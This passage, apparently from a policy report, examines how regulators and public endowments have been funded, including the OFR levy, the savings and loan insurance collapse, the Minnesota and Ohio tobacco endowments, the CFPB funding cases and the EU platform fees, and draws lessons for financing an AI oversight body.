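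The Office of Financial Research, a unit of the US Treasury created by a 2010 law to study risks to the financial system, had an even sharper fall. Twice a year the Treasury decides how much to raise and divides it among bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets and certain other large financial firms. The money funds the office, a council of regulators and some costs of planning for bank failures. *Treasury's Assessment Program*, published by the office, lists every charge since 2012.

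| Fiscal year | Total raised |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $104.2 million |
| 2020 | $49.6 million |
| 2024 | $125.5 million |
| 2026 | $70.2 million |

The half-yearly charge fell by 65 percent between October 2024 and April 2026, from $67.5 million to $23.7 million, while the banks' assets grew by about 5 percent. The charges don't exactly match the office's spending, because the Treasury sometimes draws on money it already holds, as it did when it skipped a charge in 2013. But swings this large track changes of administration much more closely than changes in financial risk.

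The same figures show that when some payers drop out, the rate can rise for those who remain. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for paying from $50 billion to $250 billion. The assets subject to the charge fell from $17.8 trillion in late 2019 to $14.3 trillion in early 2020, probably because the change took effect. The Treasury raised 7 percent more money that spring, and the rate for the remaining banks rose by a third.

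| Regulator | Stability | Growth | Protection | Independence from payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | High, with most income from yearly product fees | Nearly 12 percent a year over 25 years | Strong floor, but needs a yearly vote and a renewal every five years | Payers negotiate deadlines and terms |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Budget fully collected, but payers' bills rise as reactors close | Doubled in the 2000s, then shrank | Congress votes the budget | Payers lobby over fees |
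| Financial Conduct Authority | High | 5 percent a year | Sets its own budget | Strong, with thousands of payers |
| Ofcom online safety | Too new to judge | Too new to judge | No yearly vote on the fee | Few payers, but leaving is costly |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Steady until 2025 | 9 percent cut in 2026 | Weak, since another agency approves the budget | Strong, since audit firms pay little |
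| Office of Financial Research | Poor | Less raised in 2026 than in 2016 | Weak, since the Treasury sets the amount | Banks don't set the amount |

In this table, who sets the amount matters more than who pays it. The audit board and the research office had wealthy payers but still lost funding because an official above them could lower the charge. Of the regulators with a long record, only the Financial Conduct Authority sets its own budget, and its funding has been the steadiest. However, voters have less control over it, which defenders of yearly appropriations would consider a serious fault.

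### When the payers fail together

All these regulators assume that most of the firms that pay them will still be solvent next year. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation made the same assumption about American savings and loan associations, small lenders that took deposits and made home loans. From 1934 it insured their deposits and charged them a yearly premium of a twelfth of 1 percent of deposits. When one failed, the others' premiums covered the loss.

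Interest rates rose steeply around 1980. Savings and loan associations had to pay savers more while their existing mortgages still earned low rates, so hundreds became insolvent at about the same time. Congress then allowed them to make riskier loans, and many of the weakest took large risks and lost money. Their federal deposit insurer held $6.5 billion in 1980 and was $6.3 billion short by the end of 1986. In 1985 it had added an extra premium of an eighth of 1 percent, raising the total charge to two and a half times the old one, and the extra cost fell on the associations that were still healthy. Some of them tried to move to the banks' insurance fund, where premiums were lower, and in 1987 Congress temporarily barred them from leaving.

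The shortfall also weakened supervision. Closing an insolvent association meant paying its depositors, which the insurer couldn't afford, so regulators let many stay open and lose more money. In 1986 the Treasury proposed $15 billion in new money for the fund. The industry's trade association lobbied for much less, partly because its members would have to repay it and partly because a richer insurer could close more of them. Congress settled on $10.8 billion in 1987. The payers' influence over the budget did measurable harm, and I know of no clearer case of capture through funding among these bodies.

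By the end of 1988 the gap was about $75 billion, equal to roughly forty years of premiums even at the higher rate. Congress abolished the insurer in 1989. The cleanup cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid around $124 billion. Banks and savings associations were still paying interest on the 1987 rescue bonds in 2019.

An AI oversight body wouldn't owe anything to depositors, so a slump among its payers could cost it at most its own budget. But its income could also fall just as its work grew. Frontier developers share many investors and chip suppliers, so a downturn could hit several of them in one year. Those that survived might cut their safety teams first, which would give the overseer more to check. A reserve sized for the loss of one company in four, like the half-year's budget in the levy arithmetic, would be too small. If three of the four stopped paying and a new funding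 law took two years, the body would need a year and a half of spending in the bank, or a standing right to borrow from the treasury.

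## Public endowments and their spending rules

A reserve against a slump among the payers helps only if nobody else takes the money first. Governments have often invested money for a single purpose, and how long it stayed reserved for that purpose has depended mostly on who owned the account and how hard it was to change the law governing it.

| Endowment | Size | Owner | What it takes to get at the money | Outcome |
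|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's tobacco endowments | $1.03 billion (2003) | State | Ordinary law | Emptied in 2003 |
| Minnesota's court-supervised tobacco fund | $202 million | Nonprofit created by a court | The court's consent | Untouched in 2003 |
| Ohio's tobacco prevention endowment | $264 million (2008) | State | Ordinary law | Mostly diverted |
| US Institute of Peace | $25 million (2025) | Nonprofit created by Congress | Control of the board | Handed over in 2025, still in court |
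| Norway's oil fund | Over 20 trillion kroner | State | Majority vote in parliament | Operating |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | About $80 billion | State | Constitutional amendment for the principal, ordinary vote for the earnings | Operating |
| Nesta (Britain) | Over £300 million (2012) | Charity | Act of Parliament | Operating |
| Medical Research Future Fund (Australia) | Over A$20 billion | National government | Ordinary law | Operating |

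### Minnesota's two pots of tobacco money

Minnesota settled its lawsuit against the tobacco companies in 1998 for $6.1 billion. *Minnesota's Tobacco Settlement* (Loehrke 2002) describes how the state divided the money. Annual payments went into the general budget, and a series of one-time payments went into endowments for tobacco prevention, public health and medical training. Another $202 million went to a private nonprofit that a county court created and supervised.

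*Tobacco Settlement Endowments*, from the Office of Governor Jesse Ventura, describes Minnesota's endowments as a "long-term investment in better health". They held $943 million by August 2002, and the law let the state spend up to 5 percent of their market value each year.

The Minnesota legislature never gave the two endowments much protection. The prevention endowment's statute would have closed it in 2015 and returned the principal to the general fund (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *2003 Minnesota Statutes*, 2003). In 2002 lawmakers gave the state permission, which was to begin in July 2003, to use the principal of both endowments to pay bills while it waited for tax revenue. By that July a new governor, Tim Pawlenty, had proposed taking all the money in both to help close a shortfall of more than $4 billion.

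The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids objected that Minnesota was one of only four states that funded prevention at the minimum level federal health officials recommended. The legislature still moved the endowments' whole balance, an estimated $1.029 billion, into the general fund. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Summary of the Fiscal Actions of the 2003 Legislature*, the state had to find $4.669 billion that year, so the endowments covered 22 percent of the total. At the 5 percent annual limit, the money would have lasted twenty years even if it had earned nothing.

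The University of Minnesota's health center, one of the main beneficiaries, did little to oppose Pawlenty's reallocation plan. It had expected about $25 million a year from the endowments until markets fell. According to Minnesota Daily's *Pawlenty's reallocation plan will not adversely affect health center*, Pawlenty offered it $21.5 million a year from tobacco taxes, based on what the endowments were likely to pay in 2003. The university's Frank Cerra said that what mattered was a sustained source of money. That was a reasonable position for a medical school, but it left the endowments without an influential defender.

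The court-supervised fund came from the same settlement and served much the same purpose, but it survived the budget crisis untouched because it did not belong to the state. Neither the legislature nor the governor had direct control over it, and the nonprofit, later renamed ClearWay Minnesota, went on spending its $202 million over a planned life of 25 years (Star Tribune's *Where the Tobacco Funds Are Being Spent*). The fund was also much smaller, which probably helped protect it.

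### The Ohio ruling

Ohio's lawmakers seemed to have done more to put their money out of reach. The state expected $10.1 billion through 2025 from the 1998 settlement between the largest cigarette makers and most states. In 2000 the legislature assigned $235 million of it to an endowment for preventing smoking. It made a new foundation the trustee and specified that the state treasurer would hold the money but that it would "not be a part of the state treasury".

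On April 2, 2008, Ohio's governor and the legislative leaders of both parties agreed to spend about $230 million of the state's tobacco prevention endowment on economic stimulus, according to the Ohio Supreme Court's opinion in *Tobacco Use Prevention & Control Found. Bd. of Trustees v. Boyce* (Pfeifer, 2010). The endowment then held $264 million, according to The Ohio Channel's *Did Legislature Violate Constitution in Diverting Proceeds of Tobacco Use Prevention Fund*. The legislature passed the bill six days after the agreement.

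On the day of the vote, the foundation's director signed a contract to give $190 million to the American Legacy Foundation, a national anti-smoking charity. The foundation sued the state the next day. In May the legislature abolished the foundation, sent about $190 million to a jobs fund and left at most $40 million for tobacco prevention.

Two former smokers who had used the foundation's programs also sued, arguing that the 2000 law had created a trust that no later legislature could break. A trial judge ruled for them, but an appeals court disagreed, and in December 2010 all seven justices who heard the case upheld the appeals court's decision.

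Pfeifer started from the principle that a legislature can pass any law the constitution doesn't forbid. One legislature can't "tie the hands of its successors", so a promise in an ordinary statute lasts only until another statute changes it. Placing the money outside the treasury didn't alter this. Ohio normally takes back whatever an agency hasn't spent by the end of the budget period, and legislators routinely use such accounts to avoid that. Giving the money to the foundation didn't count as spending it either, because the foundation was a state agency. Pension funds are different, Pfeifer wrote, because they hold money for named people.

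The contract with the charity failed because the board had discussed it in a closed meeting, which broke the state's open-meetings law and made the decision invalid. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a properly made contract would have protected the $190 million.

The separate opinions by two justices are the most useful part for anyone drafting a law. Justice Gallagher thought the legislature had arguably meant to create a real trust but had failed because it named no beneficiaries. Justice Harsha pointed out that Ohio's constitution limits appropriations to two years, so money that has entered the treasury can't go into a permanent trust. Harsha thought the state should have sent the settlement payments straight to an outside account.

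An AI oversight body would struggle to pass Gallagher's test, since it works for the public at large and has no obvious list of beneficiaries. Giving the money outright to an independent charity would avoid the problem, as would amending the constitution. Pfeifer listed five states that had amended their constitutions to protect tobacco money: Florida, Idaho, Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. Ohio had done the same for its lottery revenue, which must go to education, but not for its tobacco settlement. Even a constitutional guarantee doesn't stop a legislature from cutting a program's ordinary funding, as the lottery studies found.

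Ohio broke up its tobacco settlement endowment for a stimulus package and then used the money as general revenue. By the time a court approved non-tobacco uses, $258 million was at stake, according to The Bond Buyer's *Ohio Ruling OKs Use of $258M For Non-Tobacco State Programs*, and the state had changed its plans for the money. Trachtenberg (2010), in *Ohio Court Rules Tobacco Settlement Funds Fair Game*, cites a report that it was now going to unrelated health programs, such as an expansion of Medicaid.

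### The US Institute of Peace

In 2025 the Trump administration took control of the US Institute of Peace's endowment without a new law. Congress had founded the institute in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation to study and teach conflict resolution. The endowment held $15 million in private gifts and $10 million in unspent appropriations, according to the district court's ruling on the takeover, *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (Howell, 2025).

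The law let the president remove board members only for serious misconduct, on the recommendation of eight board members, or with the agreement of four congressional committees. On March 14, 2025, the White House dismissed all the appointed members by email. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that Trump had not invoked any of those grounds. The dismissals left three members who sat on the board because of their government jobs, including the secretaries of state and defense. These three replaced the institute's president the same day.

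Later that month the two secretaries dismissed the endowment's officers and told its new head to transfer all of its assets to the institute. They told the institute's new president to transfer everything to the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. The agency received the institute's headquarters, which had cost $70 million in private gifts and $99 million in public money, at no charge. By May, the fired board members' lawyers believed the endowment had been moved too, but they didn't know where. The institute's staff had shrunk from more than 400 to four or five.

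Judge Howell declared all of this void on May 19, 2025, but the appeals court suspended the ruling in June. The three-judge panel reasoned that the institute promotes American interests abroad, and that a president who can't control it is hampered in foreign policy (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings*). In November 2025 the court refused to lift part of that suspension (Mealey's, *Partial Vacatur Of Stay Pending Appeal In Peace Nonprofit Workers' Suit Denied*, 2025). By December the State Department was using the building, Newsday reported.

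The board's case got harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect the members of some independent agencies from dismissal (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Howell had relied partly on that precedent. She had also found that the institute exercises no executive power and sits outside the executive branch, and that argument may survive.

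The appeal was still undecided in October. Raw Story's *Judges twisted the knife on 'terrified' Trump's legacy obsession* (2026) reported that the court had temporarily barred the administration from carving Trump's name into the building, and that arguments were due in November. Birle's *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (2026) reported that on November 17 a panel of the court considered the removal of members of two small government boards in light of the Supreme Court's decision. The institute's board is probably one of the two.

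Whatever the court decides, an endowment is only as independent as the people authorized to spend it. Three government officials held seats on the institute's board by virtue of their offices, and they were left in charge when the other members were dismissed. The founding law also sends all the institute's assets to the Treasury if it dissolves. A foundation or company would want to read the dissolution clause before giving money to an AI testing body with a similar charter.

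### Norway's unwritten limit

Norway has left a far larger sum mostly unspent under a rule that is not written into law. Its oil fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the state's income from oil and gas. The finance ministry owns the fund on the public's behalf, and the central bank manages it. By law, money can leave the fund only if parliament approves a transfer to the national budget.

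A political guideline from 2001 limits that transfer, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation, then estimated at 4 percent a year. In 2017 the government lowered the figure to 3 percent because it expected lower returns. A simple majority in parliament could set the guideline aside at any time.

Norway's oil fund lost 23 percent in 2008. A strict 4 percent draw would have forced the country to cut spending in a recession, but under the guideline, governments can spend more in bad years and are expected to spend less in good ones. The 2010 budget planned a draw of well over 5 percent, and by 2012 the planned draw was back under 4 percent. The draw rose above the newer 3 percent guideline during the pandemic and then came down again.

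Norway's spending rule has seldom been hard to follow, because the fund has grown so quickly. Four percent of the fund was worth about 15 billion kroner when parliament adopted the guideline, and 3 percent is worth around 600 billion kroner today. Few governments will be in that position. The money also goes into the general budget, where every party that hopes to govern can use it. Norway is therefore good evidence that politicians can keep to a payout rule for 25 years, but weaker evidence about an endowment for one small agency, because far fewer people would have an interest in keeping it intact.

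### Alaska's protected principal

In 1976 Alaska voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it, and changing that rule would take a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature and a statewide vote. The investment earnings go into a separate reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority.

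Alaska has not spent the principal of its Permanent Fund in fifty years. The fights have all been about the earnings, which the state has used to pay every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 percent of voters opposed spending some of the earnings on government. But oil revenue collapsed after 2014, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature must appropriate money for the dividend as it does for any other spending, even though a statute contains a formula for it.

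In 2018 Alaska's legislature passed a law that lets it draw a fixed percentage of the Alaska Permanent Fund each year to pay for both government services and dividends. The draw was 5.25 percent of the fund's average value over five years, falling to 5 percent from mid-2021. The law doesn't bind the legislature, but lawmakers kept to it through fiscal 2026 despite pressure for larger dividends. Governor Mike Dunleavy campaigned on a much larger dividend, and in 2019 he vetoed $130 million of the state's support for the University of Alaska before agreeing to a smaller cut spread over three years. A public body that shares a payout with a popular cash benefit has to compete with it for money.

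The older dividend formula did badly after the 2008 crash. It was based on five years of realized earnings, meaning investment income plus profits and losses on investments sold. The fund lost about 18 percent in the year to June 2009. The dividend then fell every year, from $2,069 in 2008 to $878 in 2012, even though the fund was by then worth more than before the crash. A draw set as a percentage of the fund's average value, like the 2018 draw, would have fallen much less.

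Alaska can't spend the principal of its Permanent Fund, so the yearly draw can come only from the fund's earnings reserve. If several poor years emptied the reserve, the state could have tens of billions of dollars invested and be allowed to spend none of it. The legislature made this somewhat more likely when it moved $4 billion from the reserve into the principal for fiscal 2020 and again for fiscal 2022, so that later legislatures couldn't spend the money. The fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment that merges the two accounts and caps the yearly draw at 5 percent. For an AI oversight body, a constitutional cap on the draw would be better than a ban on spending the principal, because the body could still pay its staff after a run of bad years.

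### Nesta and the Medical Research Future Fund

Britain's Nesta, originally the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, is a rare case of a government deliberately giving up an endowment. Parliament set it up in 1998 as a public body with £200 million from the National Lottery. In 2010 a new government that was closing public bodies to save money decided to turn Nesta into a charity. The change took effect in April 2012, and Nesta kept its endowment of more than £300 million.

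Nesta's endowment now belongs to a charitable trust, whose trustees decide how much to spend. Ministers can't redirect it through a budget, as Churchill did with the Road Fund. They would need an Act of Parliament to take it, which would alarm other charities. Nesta has not faced a crash on the scale of 2008 since it left government, so nobody knows how its trustees would set payouts in one.

The drawback of this independence is that the government that provided the money no longer decides what it is for. Nesta was founded as the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, but in 2021 it reorganized its work around early childhood, obesity and home heating. Its trustees may well have been right, but if the trustees of an AI testing endowment decided to work on a different problem, ministers would have little say and voters would have none. A charity also couldn't easily enforce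 rules or handle secret weapons data, so an endowment like Nesta's would suit safety research better than inspection.

Australia's national government owns the Medical Research Future Fund, an endowment set up in 2015 that reached its target of A$20 billion in 2020. An independent board invests the money, and the health minister chooses what to fund after considering an advisory board's priorities. At first the investment board also calculated the most that could be spent each year without eroding the fund.

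Because that calculation depended on market returns, weak returns early in the pandemic cut the limit for 2021-22 by about a fifth. Parliament then dropped the yearly calculation and fixed the limit at A$650 million a year from 2022-23. This gave researchers a predictable sum, as an inflation-only rule would, but one that doesn't rise with inflation. The fund has kept growing, and by 2024 the fixed sum was under 3 percent of its value. Scientists who welcomed the certainty now complain that the government is holding back money meant for research.

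In 2019 Australia's Parliament abolished a related fund, the Education Investment Fund, which paid for university buildings, and moved its roughly A$4 billion into a fund for natural disasters. Medical research has patients and doctors to speak for it, and an ordinary statute has been enough to protect its fund so far. AI testing, like university buildings, would have fewer such advocates, so an ordinary statute might not be enough to protect its fund.

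### Do institutions follow their own payout rules?

Universities do not always follow their endowment spending rules, even though they write the rules themselves and can check their own compliance. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2014), by Jeffrey Brown, Stephen Dimmock and colleagues, compared what American doctoral universities paid out of their endowments with what each university's stated policy called for. After investment losses, universities on average paid out less than their rules prescribed, but after gains they did not pay out more.

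Smoothing rules are meant to prevent sudden cuts, but these universities overrode theirs just when the rules should have helped. After the 25 percent market fall in the earlier example, a typical board would have approved less than the £92 million that a three-year average allowed. Brown and colleagues also found that endowment losses led to cuts in university staff.

One explanation for the cuts is hoarding, meaning that universities protect the size of the fund for its own sake. The cuts were especially large where the endowment was close to its value when the university's president took office. Presidents seem to dislike leaving behind a smaller fund than they inherited, which is a poor reason to dismiss staff.

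About a third of the colleges in Brown and Tiu's wider survey (a different Brown) did the opposite, topping up their payouts after the 2008 crash.

An AI oversight body's endowment may be more likely to pay out too little than to be raided, and underpayment may be harder to notice. A raid gets news coverage, but a board that spends 3 percent when its rule allows 4 percent looks prudent. Universities can rely on tuition and research grants while they rebuild their endowments, but an oversight body with no other income would have to cut testing. Its founding law should therefore set a minimum payout as well as a maximum.

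## Court rulings on regulators funded outside the yearly budget

A regulator with a guaranteed source of money can still run out if its head declines to request it. This nearly happened to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates banks, payday lenders and other consumer finance companies. Congress lets the Bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, without a yearly vote. In November 2025 the Trump administration concluded that no money was available to draw, and three federal judges have since ruled against the administration.

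Courts have also ruled on a levy on American phone companies and on an EU fee for large online platforms. Together, these cases show fairly clearly what a law must contain for an overseer's income to survive a lawsuit.

### Why the Supreme Court allowed the Bureau's funding

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" for the Bureau's work, and the Federal Reserve transfers that amount, up to a yearly cap. The cap was originally 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, according to the law firm Sidley's *US Supreme Court rejects existential threat to Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024). It is based on 2009 expenses, adjusted for inflation, and allowed the Bureau about $823 million in fiscal 2025.

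Trade associations for payday lenders challenged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules on high-interest loans. They argued that the Bureau's funding violated the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, which forbids taking money from the Treasury except "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". A federal appeals court agreed, reasoning that both houses of Congress must approve an agency's money periodically so that either house can block it by doing nothing.

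In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The Bureau's funding law specified both the source and the purposes.

The associations made three main arguments, and the Court rejected each of them:

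- **The agency picks its own amount.** The first Congresses often appropriated "sums not exceeding" a figure and left the executive to decide how much to spend below it.
- **The funding never expires.** The Constitution limits appropriations for the army to two years and sets no such limit for anything else. Early Congresses let the Customs Service and the Post Office live indefinitely on the money they collected.
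- **Congress could fund every agency this way.** The Court answered that the Appropriations Clause is only one part of Congress's power over money, and that the associations had not shown that it demands anything more than a source and a purpose.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, objected that under this test Congress could let an agency draw as much as it liked from a named source, forever. An AI oversight body would want something close to that. The Court's two requirements don't include a cap, and the early Customs Service had none. But the Bureau's law did have one, so relying on the ruling would be riskier for a statute without a cap.

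### A lower cap

In July 2025, a little over a year after the Bureau won in court, Congress lowered the cap on the Bureau's funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent in a large tax and spending law. The Senate passed the law under a procedure that lets budget bills through with a simple majority, and the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Republican senators had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that this broke the rules for such bills.

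At the new percentage, the fiscal 2025 cap would have been about $446 million instead of $823 million. The cap still rises with inflation, but at 3 percent a year it would take nearly 21 years to return to $823 million. The Bureau had no legal claim to the higher cap, just as Ohio's tobacco prevention endowment had none to its money.

In June 2026, all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the CFPB's funding and secure it (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). Even if the bill became law, a future majority could undo it too.

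### Whether "earnings" means profits

The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Bureau draw on the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve System. If that phrase means revenue, there is always money to draw, because the Federal Reserve collects interest on trillions of dollars of bonds. If it means profits, there can be nothing to draw when the Federal Reserve loses money. It began losing money in September 2022, when rising interest rates led it to pay banks more on their deposits than it earned on its bonds.

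On November 7, 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, adopted the second reading. The department then told a federal court that the Bureau expected to run out of money in early 2026, and that the Antideficiency Act would limit what the Bureau could do after that (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Federal district court clarifies CFPB injunction, rejects OLC funding theory*, 2025).

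Judge Amy Berman Jackson had already barred the administration from dismantling the Bureau, in a case brought by its employees' union. On December 30 she ruled that refusing to request money violated that order. She called the administration's new reading of the law an "unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the Bureau, Fortune (2025) reported. She noted that everyone involved had previously read the law the other way.

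Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) defends the administration's reading, arguing that Judge Jackson's creates a needless problem under the Appropriations Clause. The worry seems to be that the Federal Reserve normally hands its profits to the Treasury, so a share of those profits is plainly public money. When the Fed is making a loss, it has nothing to hand over, and it is less clear what public money the Bureau would be drawing on.

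The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group that filed a brief for current and former members of Congress, replied that a profits test would cut off the Bureau's funding during economic shocks, when consumers need it most. It would also send the Bureau back to Congress for money, which the 2010 law was written to avoid. This argument seems stronger, because Congress probably didn't intend a consumer regulator's budget to depend on whether the central bank made a profit.

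Two more judges have rejected the profits theory. In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila ruled for three nonprofit groups in California. According to the law firm Orrick's *District court rules CFPB must continue requesting funding from the Fed* (2026), he held that the director must request money and can't decide alone whether the Federal Reserve has enough earnings to provide it. He also permanently barred the Bureau from relying on the Justice Department's opinion.

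On September 25, Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon ruled for a coalition of states, finding that the CFPB's director has a legal duty to request funds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. She also found that the director's refusal to do so violated the separation of powers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026).

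By then the Bureau had resumed requesting money, with its acting director, Russell Vought, submitting a request in March 2026 under Jackson's order. In July he told a House panel that the Bureau shouldn't "exist in its current form" and urged lawmakers to rein in its funding further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. His term ended on August 1, and Mark Paoletta, the Bureau's chief legal officer, took over.

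As of December 2026, the Bureau still has its standing source of money, but the cap is a little over half the old one. All three funding rulings come from district courts, the lowest federal courts, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided what "earnings" means. That question may matter less until the Federal Reserve's next loss, because the Fed has returned to profit.

A law for an AI overseer could avoid this dispute by defining its terms. A levy on developers' "earnings" would invite the same lawsuit, because developers often spend more than they take in and could claim to have no earnings. A levy on "gross revenue" would be harder to dispute.

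### The phone levy and its rising rate

The Universal Service Fund subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics. The FCC pays for it with a charge on phone companies' revenue from interstate and international calls. The companies mostly pass this charge on to customers. Congress set no rate or maximum for the charge. Every three months a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates the programs' costs and the companies' revenue, and the FCC resets the rate to cover those costs.

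Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had in effect given away its power to tax, first to the FCC and then to a private company. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. Congress may let an agency set a charge if it gives the agency clear enough guidance, and the 1996 law on universal service contained "determinate standards", according to the law firm HWG's *Supreme Court rules that Universal Service Fund satisfies non-delegation test, is constitutional* (2025).

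The challengers wanted a rule that every law raising money must include a numerical limit. Kagan pointed out that such a limit can be too high to restrain anyone, and that a limit in words can be tight. She read the 1996 law's requirement of "sufficient" funding to mean that the FCC must raise enough to run the programs but no more than they need.

This part of the ruling is especially useful for AI oversight because an AI overseer would probably soon outgrow an inflation-linked cap like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's, while a limit tied to the cost of named tasks would grow with those tasks. The Court had approved a similar arrangement in 1989, for a levy on pipeline operators that paid for federal pipeline safety work. Congress had limited the total there to 105 percent of what it appropriated for the program, so the limit still depended on the yearly vote.

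The Supreme Court upheld the private administrator's role because the company's advice isn't binding and the FCC makes all the decisions, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. A lower court had found that the FCC's broad powers and the company's role were unconstitutional in combination. Kagan answered that two lawful arrangements don't become unlawful when combined. An AI levy law could therefore let an outside organization calculate each developer's share, provided that a public body makes the final decision.

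The ruling did not address the fund's bigger problem, its shrinking levy base. The levy rate rose from under 6 percent in 2000 to over 36 percent in 2025. The fund's spending roughly doubled in that time, so the base must have shrunk by about two-thirds, which accounts for most of the rise. Customers moved from long-distance calls to internet services, and the charge doesn't apply to internet access.

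Cost recovery kept the fund's income in line with its costs, as expected. But a charge of 36 percent on a shrinking service pushes more customers away, which raises the rate for those who remain. An AI levy on one product, such as chatbot subscriptions, could have the same problem if customers switched to AI built into other software. The law would need to let the regulator redefine the levy's base, and a European case shows how easily a regulator can get that wrong.

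### The European fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines used each month by at least about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission supervises these services and charges them for the work. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT to the services covered by these duties (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so at least one frontier developer is now subject to a compulsory supervisory fee, though the fee is not for testing models.

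To set the fee, the Commission estimates next year's costs and divides them among the services based on their monthly users and the number of days each spent on the list. It then limits each company's bill to 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit in the previous year, according to *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms* (Kroet, 2025).

The profit cap can shift a loss-making company's share of the bill onto other companies. Suppose three services with equal numbers of users share a €60 million bill, at €20 million each. If one makes a loss, it owes nothing, and the other two have to pay €30 million each or the Commission won't collect the full amount. When the Commission drafted its fee rules, the industry association CCIA (2023) objected to making other platforms cover what a capped company didn't pay. The same cap would be a serious flaw in a fee on AI companies,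 because a company can train some of the world's most capable models while losing billions. A cap based on revenue would avoid this problem.

Meta and TikTok sued over their first bills, for 2023. The law ties the fee to user numbers, but the companies had counted their users in different ways and some figures were confidential. The Commission therefore applied a single method of its own to data from two outside firms, and attached the method to each company's bill.

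The EU's General Court accepted much of this. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), it held that the Commission had good reason to use one method of counting users for everyone and was free to use outside data. But it also held that the method belonged in a delegated act, not an implementing act, because counting users was an "essential and indispensable" part of setting the fee. An implementing act, such as a fee bill, applies existing rules, while a delegated act adds to a law. The Commission can adopt a delegated act only after consulting experts from every member state, and the European Parliament and the national governments can object before it takes effect.

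The Commission objected that it would have to update such a detailed act every year as ways of estimating users changed, but the judges were not persuaded. An AI overseer funded by a levy on computing power could have the same difficulty, since the best way to measure computing power will probably keep changing. To address this, its founding law could state which parts of the method the regulator may revise on its own.

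The court annulled both bills on September 10, 2025, but didn't order refunds. It kept the bills in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to fix the method. It reasoned that immediate repayment could leave the Commission without the means to supervise anyone. The American court that stopped the nuclear waste fee was less lenient, but in that case the power companies were paying for a repository that nobody was building, while the platforms were already under supervision.

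The rulings didn't settle whether the Commission's method was fair. Tar and Newman (2025) noted in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the judges had avoided the companies' main complaints. The Commission treated the decision as a formal correction but appealed the Meta judgment in November 2025. The 12 months don't begin until the appeals end.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven pending cases over the fees, including those brought by Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando. Yet every company paid its 2025 bill on time. The total was €54.8 million, somewhat less than the British AI Security Institute's planned yearly budget.

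According to the same report, the Commission charged €58.2 million for its work in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired 80 new people later than planned. It will count the remaining €15.7 million toward the 2027 costs, which lowers the companies' bills for that year. EU law also assigns the money to supervision.

### Charging without clear authority

Older cases in Britain and the United States set a more basic requirement, that an agency needs clear permission from the legislature to charge at all. After the First World War, Britain's Food Controller licensed a dairy company to buy milk on condition that it paid twopence a gallon. In the early 1920s the courts held that this was a tax Parliament had never approved, so the company didn't have to pay, even though it had agreed to. A British AI testing body would have the same problem if it made developers pay as a condition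 of some other permission without Parliament's clear approval.

A general law from 1952 lets American agencies charge for services. The FCC used it to bill cable television companies 30 cents per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a fee under that law had to reflect the value of the service to the company that paid, and couldn't make an industry cover the cost of work done to protect the public.

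Most AI testing is of the second kind. The US center could perhaps use the 1952 law to charge a developer for a test the developer requested, but it would need a new statute to bill the whole industry.

### What courts can't protect

Lawsuits kept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau open, but the Bureau also needed money to operate while the judges decided. In February 2025 Vought told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau needed no new funds, which he justified by pointing to the roughly $712 million it already held. Without that balance, the Bureau might have closed before the first ruling on its funding, more than ten months later. The EU cases took even longer. TikTok challenged a fee issued in November 2023 and waited until September 2025 for a judgment.

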